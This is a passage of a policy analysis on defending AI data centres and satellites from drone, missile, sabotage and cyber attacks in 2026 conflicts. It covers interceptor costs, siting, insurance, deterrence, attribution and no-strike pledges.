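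Ukraine's interceptor drones are a much cheaper alternative. According to WHMI's *Iranian drone attacks strain US air defenses*, the Ukrainian non-profit Wild Hornets makes one called Sting for as little as $1,400 and claims it is 90% effective. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Ukrainian interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 drones by May 2026.

Then Russia switched to jet engines. It launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July, and Ukraine shot down a smaller share of drones than before. Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no ‘antidote’ to Russia’s new jet-powered drones* (2026) reports that the first version flew at 300 to 350 kilometres an hour, about twice as fast as its predecessor. Newer versions reach 650 kilometres an hour. Serhiy Rakhmanin, a Ukrainian member of parliament, said in NV's *Mass-producing affordable drone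 interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle* (2026) that it is possible to design an interceptor to match them, but not yet to mass-produce it cheaply.

Zoria (2026), in *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*, puts the interception rate for late September well below the roughly three-quarters reported for October. Ukraine may have improved quickly, or the sources may count differently. Meduza reports that the new, faster models cost the attacker several times as much as the old ones. The defender's costs vary far more, from $2,000 to $4 million per jet drone stopped, depending on the weapon, according to Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save $25,000*.

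### How many drones does a defence have to stop?

Whether it is worth firing a $4 million missile at a $35,000 Shahed drone depends on the value of the drone's target as well as the two prices. A gigawatt-scale data centre costs about $30 billion by Epoch AI's estimate, as much as 860,000 Shaheds. Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports higher estimates of $35 billion from the research firm Bernstein and $50–60 billion from Nvidia.

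Suppose an enemy sends 100 Shahed drones at such a site, and each one that gets through destroys ten racks. CSIS estimates that a Shahed costs $35,000, so the drones cost $3.5 million in total. Bernstein puts the cost of a rack at $5.9 million, including its share of the building and power equipment, so each hit costs the owner $59 million. With no defence, the owner loses $5.9 billion, or about a fifth of the site.

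Now add a defence. A real price is available from Aviation Week's *U.S. Commercial Firm Orders Drones To Defend Overseas Infrastructure* (2026), in which an American company ordered a $20 million counter-drone system for an oil and gas facility in the Middle East. Firing two $1,400 interceptors at each drone adds only $280,000. If the defence stops a share s of the drones, it saves s × $5.9 billion, so it pays for itself when

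s > $20.3 million / $5.9 billion ≈ 0.3%

Firing two Patriots at each drone would cost $800 million, not counting launchers and radars, and the threshold would rise to about 14%. But a defence that pays for itself may still let the site go dark:

| Goal | Share of the 100 drones to stop |
|---|---|
| Save more than a cheap defence costs | 0.3% |
| Save more than the Patriots cost | 14% |
| Have an even chance that no drone gets through | 99.3% |
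| Make each hit cost the attacker more than the owner | 99.94% |

Nearly all the real figures fall between the second and third rows. CSIS found that about 90% of Shaheds failed to reach their targets between 2022 and 2024. At that rate, ten out of 100 drones would get through and do $590 million of damage, while all 100 would cost $3.5 million. Ukraine stopped 55% of jet drones, a rate that would let 45 through. Even if each drone cost five times as much, the last threshold would fall only to 99.7%.

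These thresholds assume that the attack happens. If there is only a 5% chance of an attack during the life of the $20 million system, the system has to stop about 7% of the drones to be worth buying. That is still easy to achieve, which suggests that the owner of a gigawatt site in a dangerous region should buy one.

The damage per hit is the least certain number. A drone that struck an empty field would do none, while one that stopped the cooling could cost the owner much more than the repairs. If the owner expects a $30 billion site to last five years, each idle day wastes about $16 million, so a four-day shutdown costs more than ten racks. The Patriot option is also limited by the supply of missiles, which money can't quickly increase. Two hundred missiles are more than the US Army expected to receive in a year.

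### Spare parts, copies and smaller sites

Spare transformers and chillers are probably the best-value protection. A large transformer costs several million dollars, so even ten spares at $10 million each would add only 0.3% to the price of a gigawatt site, and could avoid a wait of more than a year for replacements. The owner has to store them far enough away that the same attack doesn't destroy them. Spares don't help if the power station or transmission line is destroyed.

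Storing copies of data abroad costs even less. At typical cloud prices of around $20 a month per terabyte, a company could store the weights of a trillion-weight model for about $40 a month. But each copy gives thieves another target, and some customers cannot legally send their data abroad. The company would also still need chips to run the copied model.

The Strategist's *Cloud to ground*, an Australian commentary on the first Gulf strikes, argues that the systems that kept running were the best distributed, not the most heavily fortified. Later events partly support this. Spreading data across availability zones in Bahrain did not save it, but most AWS customers recovered by moving to other regions. Systems therefore need to be distributed beyond the area that one enemy can hit.

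Splitting a large site into five smaller ones limits what a single attack can destroy. It costs more, because each site needs its own permits, power connection and guards. It also makes air defence less efficient. The attacker can send all its drones to one site, so each site needs enough interceptors to face the whole attack. That would still be affordable with $20 million systems, but not with Patriots.

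### Safer countries

For most AI services, users would hardly notice if the data centre were on another continent. Epoch AI calculates that a 1,000-word answer takes about ten seconds to generate, while a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo. A Gulf state could therefore serve its citizens from data centres in Scandinavia.

The main drawbacks of building data centres in a safe country abroad are political. Governments that pay for data centres usually want control over them, along with the jobs and prestige, and the host country could cut off the service. The host also needs enough electricity. Epoch AI notes that 30 gigawatts, the upper end of its forecast for American AI data centres in late 2027, would be about 5% of average generation in the United States but 90% in Britain.

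Distance also protects data centres less than it used to. A Shahed drone can fly about 2,000 kilometres, and in June 2025 Ukraine attacked air bases deep inside Russia with small drones that it had smuggled close to the bases in trucks.

### Data centres on military bases

In November 2026 the US Army offered private companies land for power plants and data centres at nine of its sites. They include Fort Bragg, Fort Hood and several depots and arsenals, some of which store or make munitions. The leases would last 25 years, and companies have until 18 January 2027 to submit proposals, according to *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026). The Army prefers projects that combine a power plant with a data centre. It will consider a power plant alone, but not a data centre alone, according to its notice, as reported in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data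 Centers* (Wilkins, 2026).

The Army seems to want the electricity at least as much as the computing. New Pentagon rules will require most bases to be able to run for at least three months without outside supplies. If the public grid fails, the leased sites must have power within an hour and keep it for at least 14 days. The terms that Cook and Wilkins describe cover power, water and leases but not air defence.

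A military base offers fences, guards and control over who enters. These help against a saboteur, a spy or a truck full of drones, which may be the more likely threats inside the United States. They do little against missiles, and in a war, being on a base may put a data centre at greater risk. Iran hit American bases in the region far more often than it hit data centres.

The main objection to putting commercial data centres on military bases is that it makes them clearer targets. A commercial data centre doesn't become a lawful target just because it stands beside one, but an enemy could more easily believe that it was doing military work, and a drone aimed at a munitions store could hit it by mistake. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) advises technology companies to publicise the civilian nature of their sites, which would be hard to do for a site inside Fort Bragg.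 A base is still a sensible place for the Army's own computing, because it keeps that work out of buildings shared with civilian users. The objection applies mainly to the commercial customers the Army hopes its tenants will bring.

### Data centres in orbit

Some companies want to put data centres in orbit. The Lowy Institute describes Google's Project Suncatcher, which would put AI chips on solar-powered satellites linked by lasers. SpaceX is also interested, though it has reportedly cautioned investors that the technology is untested. The main attractions are plentiful sunlight and the absence of local opposition, but since the Gulf strikes, safety from drones has become another.

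The first satellites launched to process data in orbit were tiny compared with data centres on the ground. In May 2025 China launched 12, the start of a planned constellation. That November the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with a single Nvidia H100 chip and used the chip to train a very small language model. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre on the ground, to have the computing power of 1.4 million H100s in 2026.

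Heat is a serious obstacle for data centres in orbit, because there is no air or water to carry it away. A radiator at room temperature sheds about 400 watts per square metre from each side, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need more than a square kilometre of radiators. It would need an even larger area of solar panels. Radiation can also damage the chips, which would be hard to replace in orbit.

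An orbital data centre would be out of reach of a Shahed drone, but its orbit is predictable and anyone with a telescope or radar can find it. An enemy could jam its links, hack it, attack its ground stations or use an anti-satellite weapon. Spreading the work over thousands of satellites would give it some of Starlink's resilience, but this works less well for training, because the chips have to be close together. An illustrative design for Suncatcher has 81 satellites within about a kilometre of a central point, so debris from one could hit the others.

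Orbit may therefore suit inference better than training, as scattered sites on Earth do. The Lowy Institute wants governments to settle the wartime legal status of orbital data centres before anyone deploys them. It also proposes direct communication between governments and operators, so that nobody mistakes a malfunction for an attack.

### Who should defend them?

States normally defend their territory, and companies pay for fences and guards. This division doesn't clearly settle who should protect a privately owned building that is worth $30 billion and is a target for cruise missiles.

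Governments can classify data centres as critical infrastructure, as Britain did in September 2024. This brings government advice and help in an emergency, but it doesn't provide missile defences. Officials would still have to choose whether to protect data centres, power stations or hospitals when interceptors ran short.

A foreign owner may have a stronger claim. Hickey and colleagues explain that many investment treaties promise "full protection and security", which obliges the host state to take reasonable care to protect foreign investments but does not guarantee their safety. The UAE could point to its expensive air defences as evidence of such care, and some treaties make exceptions for national security.

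Private companies are starting to arrange their own air defence, as with the oil and gas company's $20 million order. Impact Drones, a San Francisco start-up, plans autonomous interceptors for data centres, airports and power grids, according to ServerNews' *Impact Drones готовит автономные дроны-перехватчики для защиты ЦОД* (2026). Data centre customers are also applying pressure. The Russian insurer VSK began demanding resistance to drones when it chose a data centre for its own systems in July, months before Ukraine hit Yandex, the trade outlet CNews (2026) reported.

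Interceptors are harder to use well than to acquire. Alexei Lukatsky, a consultant at the Russian security company Positive Technologies, told the state outlet Vesti.ru (2026) that Russia had only recently relaxed its ban on private companies buying them, and that these companies had no specialists to operate them. A nervous guard could shoot down a police helicopter, and even a successful interception could drop burning wreckage on a neighbour. At a minimum, private crews would need direct access to the military's air surveillance data.

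Civilian guards who shoot down enemy drones to defend a data centre could lose their legal protection from attack, because civilians lose it while they take a direct part in hostilities. A guard defending a civilian building from an unlawful attack would have a good argument that this was not direct participation. If an army was secretly using some of the servers, the building might be a lawful target and the argument would be much weaker, but the guard would have no way of knowing this.

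### War and insurance

War exclusions in insurance policies leave many owners without cover, as the Gulf strikes showed. Insurers have good reason to exclude war, because it can destroy many insured buildings in the same week. House fires, by contrast, are mostly independent, so premiums from thousands of undamaged homes pay for the few that burn.

An insurance exclusion for acts of war clearly applies to a missile strike by a state at war, but less clearly to sabotage. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, which Western governments blamed on Russia, insurers refused to pay the drug company Merck because their policies excluded warlike acts. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023. An arson attack on a data centre far from any front could lead to a similar dispute, and the owner might find it harder to collect if the government blamed a foreign state.

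In 1941 the British government set up a compulsory scheme in which property owners paid towards the repair of bomb damage. A modern version could require data centre owners to contribute and to meet standards for spare parts and backups. Without such conditions, the public would subsidise companies that built in dangerous places.

Taxpayers have a more direct obligation if military work made the building a target. Hickey and colleagues suggest that companies ask public customers to cover losses caused by those customers' use of a service. American agencies can cover such losses only in narrow circumstances, such as when they have designated a risk as "unusually hazardous".

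### Europe's "gigafactories"

The European Union has to decide how much to concentrate its computing capacity before most of it is built. It plans a few "gigafactories", large, partly publicly funded AI data centres, so that European developers can train advanced models without relying on American clouds. After the strikes in Ukraine and Russia, a UN adviser argued in Euronews' *Data centres are the new front line* (2026) that Europe should rethink where it builds AI infrastructure and slow down its AI factories.

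The case for concentrating AI chips in a few large sites is mainly technical, since Europe would gain little from a network that is hard to bomb but can't train a leading model. The planned AI gigafactories are also smaller than their name suggests. The European Commission's 2025 plan gave each about 100,000 advanced chips, which would need roughly 180 megawatts at the power use of Nvidia's current racks. That is less than a fifth of the power of the largest American sites.

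Location may matter more than the number of sites. Paris and London are within range of Shahed drones launched from Kaliningrad, Russia's territory on the Baltic, while Madrid and Lisbon are not. Any drone would have to cross several NATO countries, though Russia also has missiles with a longer range. Even so, a government could reduce the risk at little cost by building in south-western Europe and storing spare transformers and model checkpoints away from the data centres. Slowing down construction would have a much larger downside, because Europe would rely for longer on data centres that other countries own and may not defend on its behalf.

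## Can attacks on AI infrastructure be deterred?

Air defences and backups deter attacks by denial, which means making them less likely to achieve their aim. A state can also try to deter attacks by threatening punishment. In 2026 Iran, Russia and Ukraine struck data centres even though their enemies could hit back hard. But hardly anyone had publicly threatened to retaliate for attacks on data centres in particular, so these cases are weak evidence about whether such a threat would work.

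### What punishment requires

For deterrence to work, the victim has to notice the attack, work out who was responsible, and be able and willing to respond. The attacker has to know roughly what would provoke a response (the threshold). It also has to believe that staying below the threshold will spare it, since it has no reason to hold back if it expects the same bombing whatever it does.

Let n be the probability that the victim notices the attack, a the probability that it then identifies the attacker, and r the probability that it then retaliates. If the attack is worth G to the attacker and retaliation would cost it P, a coldly calculating attacker holds back when

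n × a × r × P > G

P includes only harm that the attacker would otherwise have avoided. With invented probabilities, the three main kinds of attack compare like this:

| Attack | Noticed (n) | Attacker identified (a) | Retaliation (r) | Punishment needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile strike on a data centre | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Hack that shuts down a cloud service | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 4.2 |
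| Secret corruption of a training run | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 42 |

A threat to inflict 42 times the attacker's gain is hard to believe, especially when the victim would be risking war over what might be a faulty chip. Better detection would help more than a larger threat. If the developer had an 80% chance of noticing the corruption, the threatened loss would need to be only about 10 times the gain. The attack would also be worth less to the attacker, because the developer would lose less work.

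### Finding out who did it

A missile or drone strike is usually easy to attribute. Radar can track the weapon, investigators can identify the manufacturer from its wreckage, and Iran and Russia announced many of their strikes. One exception is the missile that hit Bank Sepah's data centre in Tehran in March, which could have been American or Israeli. Arson is harder to attribute, because a government can hire a local criminal through intermediaries.

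Jamming is also fairly easy to trace, since a jammer has to transmit and the victim can locate the source of the signal. Hacking takes longer to trace, and Western governments took about 75 days to publicly blame Russia for the Viasat attack. Hackers can also plant false clues. In 2018, Russian military hackers disrupted the Winter Olympics in South Korea with software designed to look North Korean.

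Slow attribution matters more in war than in peacetime. A government can still impose sanctions or retaliate months after a peacetime attack, but in a war, the attacker may already have gained what it wanted by then.

The victim of a corrupted training run may never look for a culprit, because engineers may mistake the damage for an ordinary fault. Even if they discover the sabotage, the saboteur may remain unknown, as with fast16. A government that wants to deter such sabotage would do better to fund independent checks on training than to threaten severe punishment.

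### Did Ukraine's retaliation work?

Ukraine is not known to have threatened Russian data centres before Russia began its campaign against Kyiv's data centres on 23 September, so the start of that campaign is not evidence that a specific threat failed. Russia had reason to expect some retaliation for attacks on the Ukrainian economy, because Ukraine was already hitting Russian refineries and warehouses, but those strikes were happening before Russia attacked the data centres.

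Zelensky presented Ukraine's first strike on Yandex as an answer to Russia's attacks on data centres. By then Russia had damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight companies in about two weeks, according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026). Russia continued its attacks after the Ukrainian response, destroying a Datagroup site on 19 October and announcing strikes on another data centre on 3 December and on a Ukrtelecom site in Kharkiv on 7 December (Sputnik's *Russia Strikes Data Center Providing Services to Ukrainian Forces* (2026)).

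In these reports, Russia's attacks on data centres became much less frequent after Ukraine retaliated, but the reports are probably incomplete, and a decline could have other causes. Russia had already hit many of the obvious targets in Kyiv, and Ukraine was moving equipment abroad or underground. Russia also stepped up its attacks on the power grid and other infrastructure as winter approached, exploiting Ukraine's shortage of Patriot missiles, according to Associated Press' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026). The retaliation didn't stop the Russian strikes, but it may have reduced them.

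Ukraine had one advantage in this exchange, because Russia was the more exposed side, according to *Data centre warfare* (2026) by DIESL, a research group at Aalto University in Finland. But the losses didn't fall mainly on the people who order missile strikes. Only about 5% of the Russian public-sector internet domains in DIESL's sample appeared to depend directly on Yandex, though some dependencies may be hidden. Meanwhile, taxi and food delivery apps failed in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, whose governments had no part in Russia's decision.

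The two sides also disagree about who is retaliating against whom. On 15 October Putin said of Ukraine, "They started it", and described Russia's attacks on energy sites and data centres as a response (The Moscow Times' *Putin Vows Retribution for Attacks on Russian Data Centers* (2026)). Russia began the autumn strikes on data centres, so his claim makes more sense if he was counting Ukraine's earlier attacks on other parts of the Russian economy.

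This is a general problem with punishing an enemy during a war. Each side can find an earlier attack to avenge, so neither expects the exchange to end if it holds back. Ukraine would have sent a clearer message if it had offered to spare Russian data centres as long as Russia spared Ukrainian ones, but no such offer is publicly known.

Russia's threats have more clearly failed to deter attacks. On 24 August, after Ukrainian drones hit warehouses of the online retailer Ozon, the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, promised new strikes in response, according to Meduza's *Kremlin on Ukrainian strikes on Ozon warehouses* (2026). He didn't mention data centres, but the threat plainly concerned attacks on large Russian companies, and Ukraine hit Yandex six weeks later.

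### Did American power protect American companies in the Gulf?

American power did not protect Amazon's data centres from Iran, a much weaker country. The United States had begun bombing Iran the day before the first strikes on them, so Iran was already suffering much of the punishment that might have deterred it. To deter Iran at that point, Washington would have had to threaten something worse or offer to hold back some of its attacks.

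The United States isn't known to have warned Iran specifically against attacking data centres. In CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, published after the first Gulf strikes, Emily Harding urged the American government to adopt a clear policy of treating an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the United States. This implies that no such policy existed. Iran therefore disregarded American military power in general rather than a specific warning about data centres.

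Harding would leave the list of protected companies vague and have the United States respond to the first violation with decisive force. A vague list would keep Iran from picking a company just outside it. But Iran might doubt that the United States would go to war over a server hall in another country, and an American president might not want to be bound by such a promise. Companies would also have less reason to avoid dangerous places if they expected the US military to retaliate for attacks on them.

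Deterrence also faces a legal obstacle. In a 2003 ruling in a case between Iran and the United States, the International Court of Justice held that an attack on an American-owned tanker sailing under another country's flag was not in itself an attack on the United States. By the same logic, a strike on an Amazon building in Bahrain is an attack on Bahrain. The United States could still respond lawfully if Bahrain asked for help defending itself.

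The missile strike on Bank Sepah's data centre may have been retaliation in kind. According to CSIS, the data centre held salary data for Iran's army and its Revolutionary Guard, and the strike disrupted their pay. Iran did not become more cautious. On the same day, a news agency close to the Guard published its list of technology targets across the region, and further attacks on Amazon followed. Neither the United States nor Israel is known to have explained the strike, so Iran may not have understood it as a warning against attacking data centres.

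Iran's attacks were partly an attempt at deterrence. RUSI thinks they fit an Iranian effort to restore its deterrence by hurting America's Gulf allies, using up air defences and imposing economic costs. In October Iran threatened more such attacks if the war escalated sharply again (Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026)). It warned again at the end of November, claiming that attacks on American AI infrastructure could cause a crisis worse than the Great Depression (Stephen N R's *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* (2026)).

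That claim is surely exaggerated, since the Gulf holds only a small part of America's AI computing. But the threat is better designed than most, because Iran has already carried out such attacks, has said what would provoke more, and implies that it will hold back if the United States does. It is unclear whether the threat has influenced Washington, because American leaders have other reasons to avoid a renewed war, including the price of fuel.

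### What governments have declared

Governments have said much more about attacks on satellites than about attacks on data centres:

| | Data centres | Satellites |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No specific threshold known | Promised in 2020 to respond to deliberate interference that affects national rights |
| NATO | No specific threshold, but promised in 2023 to respond to any deliberate attack on its members' critical infrastructure | Said in 2021 that an attack could trigger its mutual defence clause, to be decided case by case |
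| Russia | No threshold known before Ukraine's strikes; promised retaliation afterwards | The head of its space agency called disabling a country's satellites a reason for war in 2022 |
| China | No threshold known | No threshold known |
| Gulf states | No threshold known | No threshold known |

None of them is known to have said what it would do if another state sabotaged a training run or stole a model from an AI company. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the US government declared building data centres a national security imperative (American Security Project, *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure*, 2026). Other countries can infer from this that data centres matter to the United States, but not how it would respond to an attack on one.

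The United States has made broader promises in the Gulf. After Israel bombed a building in Qatar in September 2025, President Trump signed an order treating any armed attack on Qatar's territory or critical infrastructure as a threat to American security. That could cover a data centre, though the order doesn't mention one. A 2023 agreement with Bahrain commits the two countries to consult and plan a response if someone attacks Bahrain, but doesn't say what that response would be. Neither promise prevented Iranian missile and drone attacks in 2026, though by then the United States was already at war with Iran.

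NATO's mutual defence clause, Article 5, treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all. NATO has said that a cyberattack, or a series of smaller ones taken together, could trigger the clause, but it has never specified how much damage is required. The NATO treaty limits the clause to members' territory in Europe and North America and some nearby areas, so a missile that destroyed a French or American company's data centre in Dubai would not trigger it.

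CSIS's *Enter Europe’s Cyber Deterrence* argues that NATO's threat of overwhelming retaliation is poorly suited to Russia's methods, which mostly stay below the level of open war, and that the EU's reliance on norms and resilience doesn't restrain Russia enough. It calls for Europe to develop an independent deterrent. The criticism of NATO applies well to AI infrastructure, because Russia would hardly expect NATO to go to war over a burnt power transformer or a hacked cluster. A threat to retaliate on a similar scale would be more credible, but European governments would have to accept the risk of escalation.

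None of the governments that condemned Russia for the Viasat attack publicly treated it as grounds for military action, which suggests that the threshold for such action is high in practice.

### When a satellite also serves nuclear forces

Some attacks are dangerous because the victim could mistake them for preparation for nuclear war. American missile-warning satellites detect conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones. In January 2020 they spotted Iranian missiles heading for an air base in Iraq, which gave American troops time to take cover. A country fighting a conventional war would therefore have a good reason to blind these satellites, but the United States might conclude that the attacker was trying to hide an imminent nuclear launch.

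The American military's six AEHF communications satellites carry both messages for ordinary forces and orders for nuclear ones. James Acton, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this overlap "entanglement". In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States said it might consider using nuclear weapons in response to a non-nuclear attack on its nuclear command or warning systems. Russia's nuclear doctrine also allows nuclear use if an enemy's actions against critical sites would disrupt Russia's ability to retaliate.

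The United States plans to move battlefield and nuclear communications onto separate satellites. An enemy could then jam battlefield messages without disrupting nuclear ones. But it would also know which satellites to attack if it wanted to cut off the nuclear forces, and it might be more willing to attack the others.

The risk in striking a data centre is that the attacker can't see what the site does. No commercial data centre is publicly known to carry nuclear orders, but the US Missile Defense Agency already rents computing from Amazon, and other agencies could move the analysis of warning data into similar clouds. An enemy that bombed a site to slow drone targeting might unknowingly interrupt that analysis too. The victim would know what it had lost, but not that the loss was accidental.

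A study by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, and NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist concludes that using AI-enabled weapons doesn't by itself make nuclear war more or less likely, and that escalation will still depend on effects on the ground. But it adds that AI's speed, opacity and dependence on physical infrastructure leave more room for error and misperception.

The timing of an attack can make it look like the start of a war, even without any link to nuclear weapons. The Viasat attack began within hours of the invasion of Ukraine, so a government whose satellite links and data centres fail during a crisis has reason to expect missiles next. It might launch its own attack while it still can. This is a particular danger for MAIM, because a state that only wanted to stop a training run would struggle to prove that it planned nothing more.

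### The UN norm on critical infrastructure

In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, agreed on 11 norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. Under one of them, a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber operations that breach its obligations under international law and intentionally damage critical infrastructure or impair the services it provides to the public. The General Assembly then called by consensus on all states to be guided by the norms.

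The norm is voluntary, was meant for peacetime, and doesn't cover missiles. No UN body decides whether a state has broken it, so the victim has to identify the attacker and persuade others. It also discourages only operations that would break international law anyway. States disagree about what that law forbids in cyberspace, so each can claim to be complying.

The norm may not cover all sabotage of AI training. Each government decides what counts as critical infrastructure, and Britain includes data centres. But a saboteur could slightly corrupt an unreleased model without damaging equipment or interrupting a public service. Governments could close this gap by agreeing that the norm covers the integrity of data and models. UNIDIR suggests that the Global Mechanism, a new permanent UN forum on cybersecurity, discuss how to protect infrastructure that soldiers and civilians share.

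### Mutual no-strike pledges

Two enemies can agree to spare particular targets even while they fight. India and Pakistan signed an agreement in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992, including in years when they were close to war or had recently fought.

In September 2026 the United States proposed that Russia and Ukraine stop striking each other's critical infrastructure. Zelensky called it a strong proposal and said Ukraine was ready to de-escalate if Russia did the same (The Straits Times, *Zelensky says Ukraine ready for ‘de-escalatory steps’*, 2026). He wanted Ukraine's partners to ensure that Russia spared energy facilities, infrastructure and food supply routes (The Moscow Times, *Ukraine Wants Specifics From Partners on Halting Strikes, Zelensky Says*, 2026). Nine days later Russia began its campaign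 against data centres in Kyiv.

Trump also announced that the two sides had agreed not to hit energy targets, but Russia didn't immediately confirm it. The Hitavada's *‘Ukraine will halt strikes if Russia spares critical infrastructure’* (2026) reports that earlier attempts at a partial ceasefire had repeatedly collapsed within hours, and each side blamed the other. In October, Russia hit a power plant in Kharkiv within hours of another energy ceasefire that Trump had announced (IBTimes UK's *Putin 'Does Not Read Truth Social'* (2026)).

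A violation would be easy to detect because a strike on a data centre is hard to hide. The two sides would more likely argue about whether the pledge covered the building. The Yandex site in Sasovo is inside a machine-tool plant, and several Ukrainian data centres are in office blocks. Lists of protected sites, like those India and Pakistan exchange, would settle this, but they would also reveal smaller sites that the enemy might not have found.

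The bigger problem is that a pledge could benefit one side more than the other. If DIESL is right that Russia is more exposed, a pledge limited to data centres would help Russia more, while Ukraine's power stations remained under attack. Ukraine would have good reason to insist on a broader deal, which would be harder to negotiate and easier to break. The United States and China might find it easier to agree on a pledge while they are at peace. Mazarr has proposed one that covers both countries' AI, but it would also need to cover secret sabotage, and neither country could be sure the other was complying.

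### Protected status for civilian data centres

The ICRC's proposal is narrower than Microsoft's Digital Geneva Convention or the near-ban that Moffet and Travers favour. It is developing a digital emblem that medical and humanitarian organisations could use to mark their computers, like a red cross on a hospital roof. A hacker who found the mark would know to stay out. The ICRC acknowledges that the mark could also help malicious hackers find vulnerable hospitals.

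Protecting a whole data centre would require somebody to check that no army was using it. Inspectors would learn little from looking at the servers, so they would need access to customer records and perhaps to the software itself, which banks and governments would resist. Amazon says it can't see what its customers run. Even if inspectors found no military use, an army could start renting servers the day after they left. A promise from the host government would be simpler, but an enemy would have little reason to believe it in a war.

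A workable rule against attacking data centres might protect only those built for a single purpose, such as storing a country's medical records. Military use would be easier to rule out at these sites than in a commercial cloud, and an attacker would give up little by sparing them. The rule would not cover most of the sites that Iran, Russia and Ukraine hit.

### Pledges against destructive anti-satellite tests

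In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, and more than 30 other countries have since made the same promise. In December 2022, 155 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution calling on all states to make that promise. Russia, China and Iran voted against the resolution, and India abstained. Of the four countries that have carried out such tests, only the United States has made the promise.

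This pledge is the easiest of the four to verify. Radars can track the debris from a destroyed satellite within hours, and sensors can usually detect the missile launch. The United States publicly blamed Russia for the Cosmos 1408 test on the day it happened.

The pledge is meant only to prevent debris. A state can keep its missiles, test them against an empty point in space, and use them in a war without breaking it. Russia and China have instead proposed a treaty against placing weapons in space or attacking satellites. The United States objects that the treaty couldn't be verified and would let the two countries keep building ground-launched anti-satellite missiles. Neither the pledge nor the treaty deals adequately with jamming, spoofing and hacking, which armed forces use against satellite services every day and don't intend to give up.
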